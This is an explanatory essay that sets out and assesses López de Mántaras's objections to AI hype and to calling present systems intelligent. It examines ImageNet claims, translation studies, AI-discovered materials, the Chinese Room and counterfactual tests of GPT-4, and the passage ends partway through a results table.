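# Ramon López de Mántaras's criticism of AI hype and anthropomorphic language

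## Who López de Mántaras is and what he objects to

Ramon López de Mántaras is a Spanish computer scientist who has done research on artificial intelligence (AI) since 1975. For roughly the last decade he has also argued in articles, lectures and interviews that the public gets a false picture of the field. He has three objections. First, companies, newspapers and even some researchers hype AI by making claims that go beyond the evidence. Second, the words "intelligent" and "understand" do not fit present systems, which have "competence without comprehension", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Third, people who talk about a program as if it had a mind end up worrying about a future machine that turns on humanity, rather than about present systems, which already spread falsehoods and take part in decisions they are not fit for.

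That way of talking is called anthropomorphism. In *The Problem of Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture of June 2026, López de Mántaras defined it as attributing human qualities such as intention or understanding "where they do not actually exist". *El artículo que ChatGPT no quiere que leas* (2026), a guide for journalists from the Science Media Centre in Spain, quotes him but defines it more loosely as giving human qualities to something that is not human. On the looser definition, a biologist who calls a gene "selfish" and a reporter who writes that a chatbot "cheats" are both anthropomorphizing, but one can still ask whether the word is misleading or even accurate. On his definition, a description that is anthropomorphic is already inaccurate, because the machine must lack the quality attributed to it. He and his opponents dispute whether language models understand anything,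 so the looser definition is the fairer one to judge him by.

In an April 2025 podcast interview listed by Cotec (2026), a Spanish foundation for innovation, López de Mántaras insisted that AI is software and proposed "advanced information processors" as a better name. He does not always use such neutral terms himself. In 2020 he complained about people handing decisions to "stupid machines", a phrase that also attributes a human quality to software.

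### Career

López de Mántaras founded the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), which is outside Barcelona and belongs to Spain's national research council (CSIC). He was still its director in 2017, but Carles Sierra held the post by June 2019, according to CSIC's debate announcement *De los robots autónomos a la automatización del trabajo* (2019). López de Mántaras is now an emeritus research professor there. The CV printed with his February 2026 lecture in Barcelona, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* (2026), lists doctorates in physics (Toulouse) and computer science (Barcelona), a master's degree from Berkeley and more than 300 scientific papers. His main awards are the Robert S. Engelmore prize of the American AI association (2011), the Distinguished Service Award of its European counterpart (2016), the Donald E. Walker prize of the International Joint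 Conferences on AI (2017) and Spain's national research prize for mathematics and information technology (2018).

Much of his scientific work concerns case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding the most similar one it has stored and adapting its solution, roughly as a doctor might recall an earlier patient. He has also worked on learning from experience, in which a program or robot improves by trying actions and recording the results. In a 2015 study, his group trained a robot to balance a double inverted pendulum, then transferred what it had learned to a second robot learning to walk. The second robot learned considerably faster than it would have without this help. Five years later, he still called the results in this area incipient. He continues to research transfer between tasks, and his other current topic is how machines can learn causes and effects.

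*¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*, by López de Mántaras and Brunet, divides AI into a knowledge-based kind, where people analyze which concepts a problem needs and build them into the program, and a data-based kind. Case-based reasoning, López de Mántaras's own specialty, developed on the knowledge side. The systems he criticizes come from the data side, which now makes up most of the field. His background may help him see weaknesses that enthusiasts overlook, but it may also make him slow to credit the other side's successes. To his credit, he criticizes his own side too, holding that the older, logic-based programs lack understanding just as neural networks do.

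### The texts and their changing targets

His criticism appears in texts from 2017 to 2026. The technology changed more in those years than his objections did, so the date of each text matters.

In August 2017, López de Mántaras gave an interview to the Spanish bank BBVA, published as *Artificial intelligence is not around the corner* (2017). He criticized image recognition and machine translation. He said a vision system had described a baby with a toothbrush in front of its face as a baby holding a baseball bat, because the internet is full of photographs of children with bats. He called Google Translate "pretty stupid and fragile". He also rejected the idea that AI means the end of humanity, and said the people promoting it were not experts in the field.

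The same year, he and other experts drew up the Barcelona Declaration, a statement on how Europe should develop and use AI. He and the Belgian researcher Luc Steels published it in the journal *AI Communications* in December 2018. Prudence is among the principles it recommends. López de Mántaras later cited the rollout of face recognition by companies and governments as an example of imprudence, because changing a few pixels, in a way no person would notice, can make an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich.

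*Towards artificial intelligence* (López de Mántaras, 2018), a later article for a journal of the University of Valencia, sets out most of the vocabulary he still uses. His fullest statement is *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* ("The new clothes of artificial intelligence"; López de Mántaras, 2020), published in the magazine *Investigación y Ciencia* in July 2020. In it, he compared AI to the emperor in Andersen's tale. The new clothes were deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and he examined its three showpieces: image recognition, board games and language. The article ends with a call to regulate AI as soon as possible.

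In the slides for his 2024 lecture at the CSIC, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, López de Mántaras (2024) described ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, as producing plausible text while understanding absolutely nothing of it. His popular book *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* (2024) appeared in Spanish the same year, a year after the Catalan original. In the preface, he warned that many of the results it described would soon be out of date. In 2026 he gave the Barcelona lecture on 18 February and the lecture on anthropomorphism in Santiago de Compostela in June. He also spoke about marketing and the fear of extinction at a press briefing on 18 September, reported in SMC España's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026).

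By then the argument had moved again, from chatbots to agents. In *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, a report for the news agency EFE, Mayo (2026) wrote that the talk of AI destroying humanity was about agents, which act with more autonomy and less human supervision than a chatbot that finds and writes content.

One part of his early case no longer holds. He told BBVA in 2017 that a machine could hold something like an intelligent conversation within a narrow field such as banking, but that outside it "the conversation is over". He expected general question-and-answer exchanges with real semantic depth to take decades. Chatbots that talk fluently about nearly anything arrived about five years later. He answers that they still lack that depth, but his case now depends more on the second objection. Since ChatGPT, he can no longer rely on the conversation breaking down, and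 has had to argue that even a sustained conversation may involve no understanding.

### Specific and general AI

López de Mántaras uses the term "specific AI", which others call "narrow AI", for systems built for one kind of task. General AI, which nobody has built, would have the whole range of human intellectual abilities. His standard illustration, in both the 2018 article and the book, is a chess program that plays at grandmaster level but cannot play draughts. It would need a new design and new training to play the simpler game, whereas a human chess player can learn draughts in a few minutes. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but López de Mántaras pointed out that it used a separate network for each game and trained each from zero. What it learned in one game therefore did not carry over to another, even between chess and shogi.

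He objects to presenting the results of specific AI as steps to general AI, not to specific AI itself. The 2024 slides admiringly list many of these results: AlphaFold, which largely solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold; a related system for identifying mutations that can cause disease; control of fusion reactors; early estimates of an earthquake's strength; and programs that prove theorems. He thinks the main obstacle to general AI is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people acquire by living in the world.

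He separates this distinction from another that readers often confuse with it. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a computer that is a mind rather than a simulation of one. López de Mántaras explained that any strong AI would have to be general, but a general AI need not be strong, because a machine could perform the whole range of human tasks without being a mind. His definitions, at least, allow for a general AI that understands nothing, so good performance across many fields would not by itself refute his views on understanding.

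Today's language models fit poorly into the two categories. A single model translates contracts, writes software and answers questions about medicine, which no chess program could do, so "built for one kind of task" hardly describes it. López de Mántaras partly acknowledges this. In the 2024 lecture he still classified all progress to date as specific AI. At the September 2026 briefing, however, he contrasted ChatGPT and Claude, as general-purpose tools, with systems such as AlphaFold, and SMC España quotes his wish to steer the field towards "far more specific" systems. A tool can serve many purposes and still fall short of the full human range, but the test with chess and draughts no longer shows that shortfall, so he needs other evidence for it.

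López de Mántaras thinks general AI is worth pursuing and treats its possibility as an open empirical question, though readers sometimes assume he rejects it as impossible or not worthwhile. He ranks it as a scientific goal with explaining the origin of life or of the universe. In the 2020 article he gave two reasons to pursue it, which were to find out what intelligence is and to get much better applications than the present ones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, proposed in 1975 that any physical system able to store, combine and transform symbols has what it needs for intelligent action, whether it consists of circuits or nerve cells. For López de Mántaras, the scientific purpose of general AI is to test this hypothesis on computers. He wrote that he could not imagine what advances a general AI with a body would require, or whether anyone would ever achieve it,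 but that researchers should not give up on it. He is much less open-minded about the current route, and in the 2024 slides he describes generative AI as not the way to general AI but "quite the opposite".

### How a neural network learns

His second objection depends on how these systems work, which he explains at some length. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. In the earliest version, from 1943, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights on the connections, which hold whatever the network has learned.

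Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. The computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. These numbers enter the first layer, where units respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers respond to combinations of edges, such as an ellipse that may be an eye, and the last layer responds to whole objects. At the start all the weights are random, so the output is useless. In López de Mántaras's example, the network is given a picture of a cat and outputs 70% "dog" and 30% "cat".

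People have labelled the picture beforehand, so the right output is known to be 100% "cat" and 0% "dog". An algorithm compares the network's output with this and sends the error backwards through the layers, from the last to the first, changing the weights so that the same picture would give an output closer to the label next time. The training set has to go through the network an enormous number of times before the weights settle, after which the network can classify photographs that were not in the set. López de Mántaras objects to the common remark that such networks learn by themselves. People have to label the pictures, and engineers have to choose the number of layers and many other settings, largely by trial and error.

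Text needs one more step, because words must first be turned into numbers. A program assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates, so that words which often occur together in texts lie close to each other. The space has many dimensions because a word can have several meanings. His example is the Spanish *banco*, which means both a bench and a bank. Its vector lies near that of *asiento* (seat) in one dimension and near that of *caja de ahorros* (savings bank) in another, while the vectors for seat and savings bank lie far apart. With invented coordinates of (0.9, 0.9) for *banco*, (0.9, 0.1) for *asiento* and (0.1, 0.9) for *caja de ahorros*, *banco* is 0.8 from each of the others, and they are about 1.13 from each other. The program derives word positions entirely from statistics on which words occur together, without any definition of a bench.

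The systems that his 2020 article describes feed these vectors into recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Each unit receives signals from the layer below and from units in its own layer a moment earlier, which gives the network a kind of short memory that links a word to the one before. Current language models instead use the transformer, which dates from 2017 and was already the dominant design when his article appeared. It relates each word directly to all the earlier words in a long text, so *banco* gets a different vector after "park" than after "mortgage". Developers train these models first to predict the next word and then, with rewards, to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The result of each action becomes part of the text from which the model produces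 the next action.

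## The claims by companies and newspapers that he calls exaggerated

López de Mántaras calls a claim about AI exaggerated when it goes beyond the findings of the study behind it. In the 2020 article, he quotes headlines and company statements, then checks what the researchers measured.

In Andersen's tale, swindlers sell an emperor clothes that do not exist, and his courtiers praise them anyway. López de Mántaras says that AI is naked like the emperor, because deep learning has not brought it close to general intelligence. He blames the field's approach, not a lack of computing power or a few missing details. The comparison is a little unfair, since the emperor's clothes were imaginary and deep learning works. He acknowledged this during the Covid-19 pandemic in Barcelona City Council's interview *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, saying that the enthusiasm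 for AI "has solid foundations". He thinks the imaginary part is the general intelligence that people infer from the results.

### Computers against people at recognizing images

His main example is a Guardian headline of 13 May 2015, *Computers now better than humans at recognising and sorting images*. The story was about an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs from ImageNet, a database of labelled images, into a thousand categories. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had reached an error rate of 4.58%, compared with "around 5%" for "the typical human".

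López de Mántaras objected that the program could name five categories for each picture and was marked correct if any of them was right. When only the first guess counted, he wrote, its error rate rose to 18%, far above the human rate. He added that the human rate came from a single person, so an accurate headline would have named that person as the one computers had beaten.

The first of these objections is weaker than it looks because López de Mántaras compared the machine's first guess with a human's best of five. The human test appears in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), in which a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% on the same task. The person made 5.1% errors, also with five guesses, and would have made more with only one. López de Mántaras also credits the Toronto team that started the boom in 2012 with 85% accuracy, without mentioning that this figure also allows five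 guesses.

The organizers had adopted the rule because a photograph may show several objects but carry only one label. ImageNet (2012) explained that a program should not lose points for naming an object that was in the picture. According to earlier research cited in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), roughly 20% of the images have more than one valid label, so some of the 18% were probably reasonable answers.

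His point about the single participant is much better. That person had practised on the contest's images and used a special interface that showed 13 examples of each category, so they were hardly a "typical human". They also labelled only 1,500 pictures. With an error rate of 5.1%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.57 percentage points (the square root of 0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), which gives a 95% range of about 4.0% to 6.2%. The scores of Baidu, Microsoft and Google (4.8%) all fall inside that range, so the test could not show that any of them had beaten even this one person.

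López de Mántaras does not mention a further problem. The contest allowed two submissions a week, but ImageNet (2015) reported on 2 June that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times. Someone who tests many slightly different programs can pick the one that happens to score best. The organizers said the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu not to take part for 12 months. Ren Wu signed the team's apology, but after Baidu dismissed him he told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules".

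The Microsoft team had warned that its result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The Guardian's headline left out this caveat, so it was an exaggeration by López de Mántaras's definition, despite the problem with his 18% figure. On the contest's own measure, however, machines soon clearly outperformed people. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate for 2017 as 2.25%, after which the organizers retired this part of the contest. In the Barcelona interview, López de Mántaras called the headline a "gross exaggeration" but the advance behind it "a giant leap", which seems about right.

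### Translation

The 2020 article quotes three claims about language. In September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* wrote that Google's new service translated almost as well as people. In October, *Wired* wrote that IBM's Watson spoke nine languages fluently. In March 2018, Gereon Frahling, president of the translation company DeepL, said that its neural networks had developed an astonishing sense of understanding.

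López de Mántaras describes the kind of study behind such claims. Bilingual raters marked hundreds of sentences, some translated by a program and some by professionals. For each kind of translation, the researchers averaged each rater's marks, then averaged those averages. He objects that an average can hide terrible translations. On a scale of 0 to 10, a system that gets 10 for half its sentences and 4 for the rest averages 7, the same as one that gets 7 every time, but anyone translating a contract would want the second. He also objects that the raters saw isolated sentences, although a good translation often depends on the rest of the text, and that the sentences came from news stories and Wikipedia, whose writers tend to avoid ambiguity.

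These criticisms of the studies are fair, though the first would also apply to the professionals' averages. They weaken Frahling's claim most, because the raters scored the quality of translations, and even a perfect score would not have shown that the program understood anything. The *MIT Technology Review* headline was much closer to what the studies measured.

The systems have changed more since 2016 than the criticisms have. Current language models can draw on a whole document, so isolated sentences are an even poorer test now. A test that met López de Mántaras's objections would use long, ambiguous texts and count serious errors as well as average the marks. He found Google Translate very useful for getting the gist of a text in an unknown language, but wrote that a person "always" had to correct the result for anything more demanding. His criticisms of the studies did not support so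 strong a claim.

### AlphaGo Zero and knowledge

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned go in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself. Several media outlets repeated the lead researcher's remark that the program could create knowledge by itself.

AlphaGo Zero used reinforcement learning, which López de Mántaras explains with a mouse in a maze. The mouse wanders at random until it finds cheese at the exit. The last choice it made then gets a high value, some of which passes back to the choice before that, and so on towards the entrance. After many runs, the values lead the mouse straight to the cheese. In go, board positions correspond to the junctions and legal moves to the corridors. Nobody gives the program examples of the right move in each position.

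López de Mántaras replies that even AlphaZero, the program's extended version, could not transfer skill between games. This is a good answer to anyone who saw the program as a step toward general AI, but it does not address the researcher's remark. "Creates knowledge" is defensible in the sense that a program can discover strong ways of playing go without human examples, even if it is useless at chess. "By itself" is harder to defend, because engineers chose the learning method and the reward and designed the network.

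López de Mántaras went further in *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), an article for a Catalan technology journal, where he wrote that deep-learning systems do not really learn anything, at least in the human sense. His evidence was what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers train a go-playing network to tell cats from dogs, it loses its ability to play go. This shows that such a network fails to build up skills one after another as people do. But a program that can beat the best human players has clearly learned something, so his claim depends largely on the qualification "in the human sense".

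### Two papers on new materials

In the slides for his 2024 lecture, López de Mántaras attacked two papers in the journal *Nature*. He wrote that together they claimed the discovery of more than 2.2 million new materials with AI and the automatic synthesis of 41 of them, and that critics had quickly "discredited" these claims. In support, he included an unattributed quotation saying that most of the materials made were misidentified and the rest were already known. He added that a sample of 250 compounds had turned out to be mostly junk.

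The papers made different claims and drew different criticisms. In the first, Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME to predict crystals that ought to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri replied that these were proposals. The Stack quotes them as saying that the 384,870 compositions in the project's database of stable structures "cannot yet be regarded as materials", because nobody had shown that they do anything useful. According to *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?*, a digest of a *Nature* feature, they also noted that more than 18,000 of the predicted compounds contain very scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. In their published critique, quoted by 404 Media, they wrote that many of the compositions were trivial variations on known materials but that the underlying approach seemed sound. They were harsher in an interview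 with 404 Media, in which Cheetham said the paper "falls way short" of being a useful, practical contribution for experimental scientists. They complained that the predictions lacked novelty and usefulness, which is a milder criticism than "discredited".

The second paper reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Its software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which indicate how atoms are arranged. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. The predicted crystals were ordered, meaning that each element had its own positions. They found that in about two thirds of the cases, the laboratory had probably made a known compound in which different elements share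 positions at random. Most of the others were already in the literature.

The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in a 2026 *Author Correction*, acknowledging that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. By "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, an example of the data contamination that López de Mántaras warns about in the same slides. They rechecked the other 40 patterns by hand, confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the count is now 36 successes from 57 targets. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials", though *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) still cites the old title.

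The two sides still count successes differently. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Many of the 36 would fail a stricter standard that requires the predicted ordered structure and a compound nobody had reported.

"Discredited" is a fair description of the claim that A-Lab made 41 materials new to science, which its own authors no longer make, but it is too strong for the laboratory's ability to carry out syntheses by itself. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports this ability, and treats it separately from the criticism of GNoME's predictions, which López de Mántaras's slide combines with the criticism of A-Lab.

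He is right to be wary of long lists of predicted materials, though. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that other databases list as stable or nearly so, by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before. Some of the rest might form by another method. Success also depends heavily on the choice of targets. The team cites one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15.

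### Why he thinks people exaggerate

López de Mántaras mainly blames financial motives for the exaggeration. In 2020 he attributed inflated claims about language technology to fierce competition for the very lucrative market in translation and personal assistants. In 2024 he wrote that the big technology companies' true aim was to attract venture capital and raise their share prices. The Baidu affair is consistent with this explanation, since its team broke the rules while competing with Google and Microsoft over tenths of a percentage point.

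Companies with a motive to exaggerate can still make true claims, however, and commercial pressure can also lead them to play down AI. In the Barcelona interview he recalled that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's executives denied that it was AI because they were afraid of scaring customers. Microsoft's researchers had as much to gain as Baidu's, but they published the warning that was missing from the Guardian's headline.

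He also thinks the public is easily persuaded. In the 2022 article he imagined showing Isaac Newton a smartphone. Newton could not have distinguished it from magic, so he might well have believed that it could run forever or turn lead into gold. López de Mántaras argued that, similarly, when people hear that a program has mastered one difficult skill, they assume it can do almost anything a person can.

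The headline of the Barcelona interview exaggerates his own views too. In the headline, he claims that a good AI system would anticipate a new pandemic by two or three weeks. In the printed answer, he says only that a system with plenty of high-quality data could detect unusual patterns, which experts would have to interpret, and that this might save weeks. In the same interview, he warns that inflated expectations could bring another AI "winter", a period when interest in the field collapses.

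### The record of forecasts

In July 2020 López de Mántaras wrote that robust conversation with machines on a wide range of subjects was still a very distant goal. He did not expect it to come from techniques that only analyze huge amounts of data. ChatGPT, which was built with such techniques, appeared less than two and a half years later. By late 2026 people were using chatbots for long conversations about almost anything, so "very distant" was wrong on any ordinary reading, although he could reply that a chatbot that still makes things up is not robust. He had made much the same mistake in his 2017 interview with BBVA.

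His other example in 2020 was a household robot that loads a dishwasher. It would have to tell plates from phones, newspapers and leftovers, find dishes hidden under others in the sink, judge how fragile each one was, and cope with a child running in. He wrote that nobody in AI knew how to solve these problems, even for a single kitchen. He was mainly describing the field in 2020, and gave no date for a solution. A film of a robot filling a rack with clean plates would not refute his claim, because the robot would have to manage in a real, untidy kitchen. His 2024 slides still treat the job as undone, and end with the wish that AI would wash his clothes and dishes so that he could make art and write, and not the reverse.

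That complaint fits a point he got right in the Barcelona interview, where he said that machines could already write routine newspaper articles and prepare parts of a lawyer's case but lacked the dexterity for household chores and much of an electrician's work. Those remarks were a better guide to which jobs AI would reach first than his forecast about conversation was to its progress there.

His forecasts in the 2022 article have a mixed record. He thought systems that could do several different tasks very well were possible in the medium term, and they arrived sooner. He expected them to combine learning from data with logic-based reasoning, but today's language models owe their breadth mainly to learning from data. He also saw no sign that anyone would solve the problem of common sense in the short or medium term, and whether that forecast has held depends on what counts as common sense.

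He contrasts all this with the optimists' much longer record of failed predictions. In an interview for an award from Galicia's professional association of computer engineers, summarized in Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026), he recalled that people in the 1960s were already promising AI comparable to human intelligence within 15 or 20 years. "We are in 2026 and that is not reality", he said. Even the latest of those forecasts was for 1989, so they were wrong by more than 35 years, a far bigger error than his own. These failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date for general AI, but they are weak evidence of how close present systems are. The forecasters of the 1960s had nothing like a language model, and since 2017 López de Mántaras's own errors about language have all been underestimates.

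## Why he says AI systems are not intelligent and do not understand

In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras wrote that AI still had nothing that truly deserved the adjective "intelligent", adding "in the human sense" in brackets. In the same slides, he defined AI as the design of software that solves complex problems which people need intelligence to solve. These statements are compatible because the definition leaves open whether the software itself is intelligent. A pocket calculator, for example, can do long division without any intelligence, although a person needs some to do it.

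The words in brackets can mean only that machines solve problems differently from people, which hardly anyone disputes, or that machines understand nothing at all. López de Mántaras usually means the latter. The abstract of his February 2026 lecture still attributes "competence without comprehension" to current systems, on the grounds that they lack basic knowledge of the world.

Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" mainly about evolution. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a computer does arithmetic without knowing what a number is. In 2020 López de Mántaras suggested using the phrase to define present AI as the area of computing that gives machines abilities without the capacity to understand. This definition summarizes his view neatly but doesn't support it, since anyone who doubts the view will reject the definition.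 Dennett's own views also partly conflict with López de Mántaras's. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and grows out of many competences, none of which involves comprehension by itself. On that account, a system that keeps gaining competences may be moving toward understanding.

López de Mántaras makes two kinds of argument for the strong reading, and he often mixes them. The conceptual argument is that computers manipulate symbols by form alone, that form alone cannot produce meaning, and that symbols acquire meaning only for something with a body that acts in the world. The empirical argument is that AI systems fail at tasks that anyone with understanding could do.

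### Do language models handle only form?

A language model receives numbers that stand for words and calculates which word should come next. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, argue that we can explain such a system without mentioning understanding. A machine can infer an algorithm's steps from data and carry them out without grasping what the data or the task means. They count a system as intelligent if it learns to solve a task efficiently and accurately, so in their view a machine can be intelligent without understanding anything.

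Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's argument proves less than it seems to. One could also describe a brain as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, without mentioning understanding, and people would still understand things. They also define understanding as relying on intuition rather than rules, and intuition as something other than computation, so by their definitions no program could understand anything.

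Research on what happens inside the models offers a better objection to the premise. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies which found that models trained only on text form internal representations of the things the text is about. In one of them, Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello games that listed each move as a square, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to continue games with legal moves, and Li and colleagues could tell from its internal activity which discs lay on which squares. When they changed that activity to represent a flipped disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board.

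So a network trained on form can build and use a working model of the situation that produced the form. "It only handles word statistics" is therefore a poor description of the network, even though it learned through statistics. But Othello is a simple world of 64 squares, and a kitchen or a quarrel is much harder to represent. Someone who accepts the result can also ask whether the representation means anything to the network, which is the question behind López de Mántaras's next premise.

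### The Chinese Room

López de Mántaras supports the claim that form alone cannot produce meaning with a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a set of rules, in English, for turning strings of Chinese characters into other strings. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out the resulting characters. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a fluent speaker, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

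Critics answered with the systems reply, which holds that understanding belongs to the whole system formed by the man, the rules and the characters. The man is only one part of it, much as a nerve cell is one part of a brain. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics were not persuaded, because a man who carries out a program in his head might be running a second system whose knowledge he does not share. Dennett was among those who rejected Searle's argument.

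López de Mántaras sides with Searle. He says that the person, the rules and the symbols together do not understand Chinese, because they only manipulate symbols without regard to meaning. He restates Searle's position without answering the systems reply, according to which enough symbol manipulation, organized in the right way, can amount to understanding.

He also writes that time has proved Searle right, and compares the room to Google Translate, which does not understand the texts it translates. This mixes the two kinds of argument. Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly, so the quality of a translation can neither support nor weaken his argument.

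### Whether meaning needs a body

Despite Searle's argument, López de Mántaras has not given up on machines that understand. He notes that Newell and Simon, whose hypothesis he wants general AI to test, never said that symbol processing had to ignore meaning. In 2020 he wrote that without a body, neither the symbols of logic-based AI nor the internal state of a neural network can acquire meaning for the machine. A robot could connect what its sensors register now with representations it formed from earlier perceptions. He credits the idea that a body is necessary to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, who argued that living things owe their intelligence to being in an environment they can interact with.

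His institute tried this on a small scale in 2015, when a group there placed iCub, a humanoid robot, at a virtual musical keyboard. By pressing keys and listening, the robot learned which finger positions caused which notes and could then reliably reproduce sequences of notes. The Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Physical AI and Common Sense*, an account of one of his talks, presents the experiment as support for the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children build knowledge by acting on things.

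The experiment shows that a robot can learn some causes and effects by acting. It does not show that a machine needs a body to learn them, and another of his examples suggests that it doesn't. DeepMind's PLATO system learned from videos that objects continue to exist, without anyone labelling the objects for it. The Bankinter Innovation Foundation presents PLATO as an example of the approach he favours, but it learned only by watching. If watching is enough to gain such basic physical knowledge, a body is only one source of it.

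Following the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Adnan Darwiche, López de Mántaras also wrote that deep learning finds correlations but cannot learn that the sunrise makes the cock crow, rather than the reverse. This is a real problem for a system that has only a record of sunrises and crowing. But a language model is also trained on what people have written about why cocks crow and what happened when somebody kept one in the dark. An agent can also run experiments without anything resembling a body, by changing a line of a program, running it and checking the result.

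Developers have also built systems that connect words with images and movements. The 2024 slides mention DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Such systems weaken the argument that AI lacks understanding because it lacks a body. If López de Mántaras is right that a body supplies meaning, they already meet part of his condition, and the claim that AI understands "absolutely nothing" needs another defence.

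López de Mántaras could answer that they have too little experience of the world, or the wrong kind, but Searle's argument doesn't easily support that answer. Searle considered putting his room inside a robot, with a camera sending in signals and the man's output moving the arms. He rejected the proposal because the camera's signals would be just more meaningless symbols to the man. Searle's objection, if correct, also rules out López de Mántaras's own remedy. If it is wrong, then the right connections to the world can give symbols meaning, and how much connection is enough becomes a question for research. López de Mántaras seems less certain about this than about his other points. In the slides he wrote that deep understanding requires a model of the world, and then asked whether a machine could learn one without a body.

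### Common sense and the story of Juan

The empirical argument concerns common sense. López de Mántaras gives simple examples in the slides: children are born years after their parents, the dead stay dead, and if someone pricks an apple with a needle and says that afterwards "it" had a hole, "it" means the apple. People use such knowledge quickly, but he insists that they have to reason with it as well as recall it.

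His best illustration is a short story in the 2020 article. Juan had no cash. After dinner on Friday, he took his card to the only cash machine in his village, but it was out of order and swallowed the card. On the way home he met a friend, and they went to the village bar for a beer. They had more than one, and Juan came home tipsy.

Any reader infers much that the story leaves out. The card was a bank card, and Juan got no money. The friend must have paid for the beers, unless the owners knew Juan, as people in a small village would, and let him pay later. The beer contained alcohol, which explains his mood. He got home late without his card and could not recover it before Monday. López de Mántaras wrote that no language system could make these inferences. He argued that if such systems understood what they read, they could answer questions whose answers the text does not state. He also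 cited a user who told Apple's assistant Siri to add "the following" to a shopping list, and Siri added those two words.

This was reasonable in 2020 but is no longer true. Current chatbots easily explain who probably paid for Juan's beers. They may have read the explanation in training, since the article prints the inferences straight after the story, but they can usually also fill in the gaps in a new story that a reader writes, such as one about a lost key or a burnt dinner.

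In his 2024 book, López de Mántaras cites a 2023 survey by Ernest Davis of tests meant to measure common sense in AI systems. The tests had serious gaps, and López de Mántaras concluded that there was no reliable way to tell how much common sense the systems had acquired. He should therefore be cautious about saying that they have none, for the same reason that people should distrust a company that announces a high score.

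### Chess with the knights and bishops swapped

By 2024 López de Mántaras needed a test that fluent chatbots could still fail, so he chose a counterfactual test, which changes the rules of a familiar task to keep a model from relying on solutions it has seen. In his slides, he asks whether GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, "recites" or reasons, and says that this test gives the answer.

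He gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether a chess opening is legal. In one opening, White's bishop moves one square diagonally from f1 to e2, which is legal once the pawn on e2 has moved. If knights and bishops swap starting places, the same move is illegal because the piece on f1 is now a knight, which cannot move that way. He reported that GPT-4 was right 90% of the time with the ordinary rules and 54% with the pieces swapped, when guessing would give 50%.

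The example and figures match the study by Wu and colleagues, except that he rounds 87.8% to 90%. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 400 openings, half legal only in ordinary chess and half legal only in the variant. Its score of 53.6% in the variant is consistent with guessing, which would average 50% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. To check that GPT-4 had processed the new rule, the researchers also asked it where the knights and bishops started. It gave the correct squares every time but could not use them to judge whether the openings were legal.

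Chess was one of 11 tasks in the study. The results below are for GPT-4 when the researchers told it to think step by step.

| Task | Change to the rules | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program prints | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
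| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
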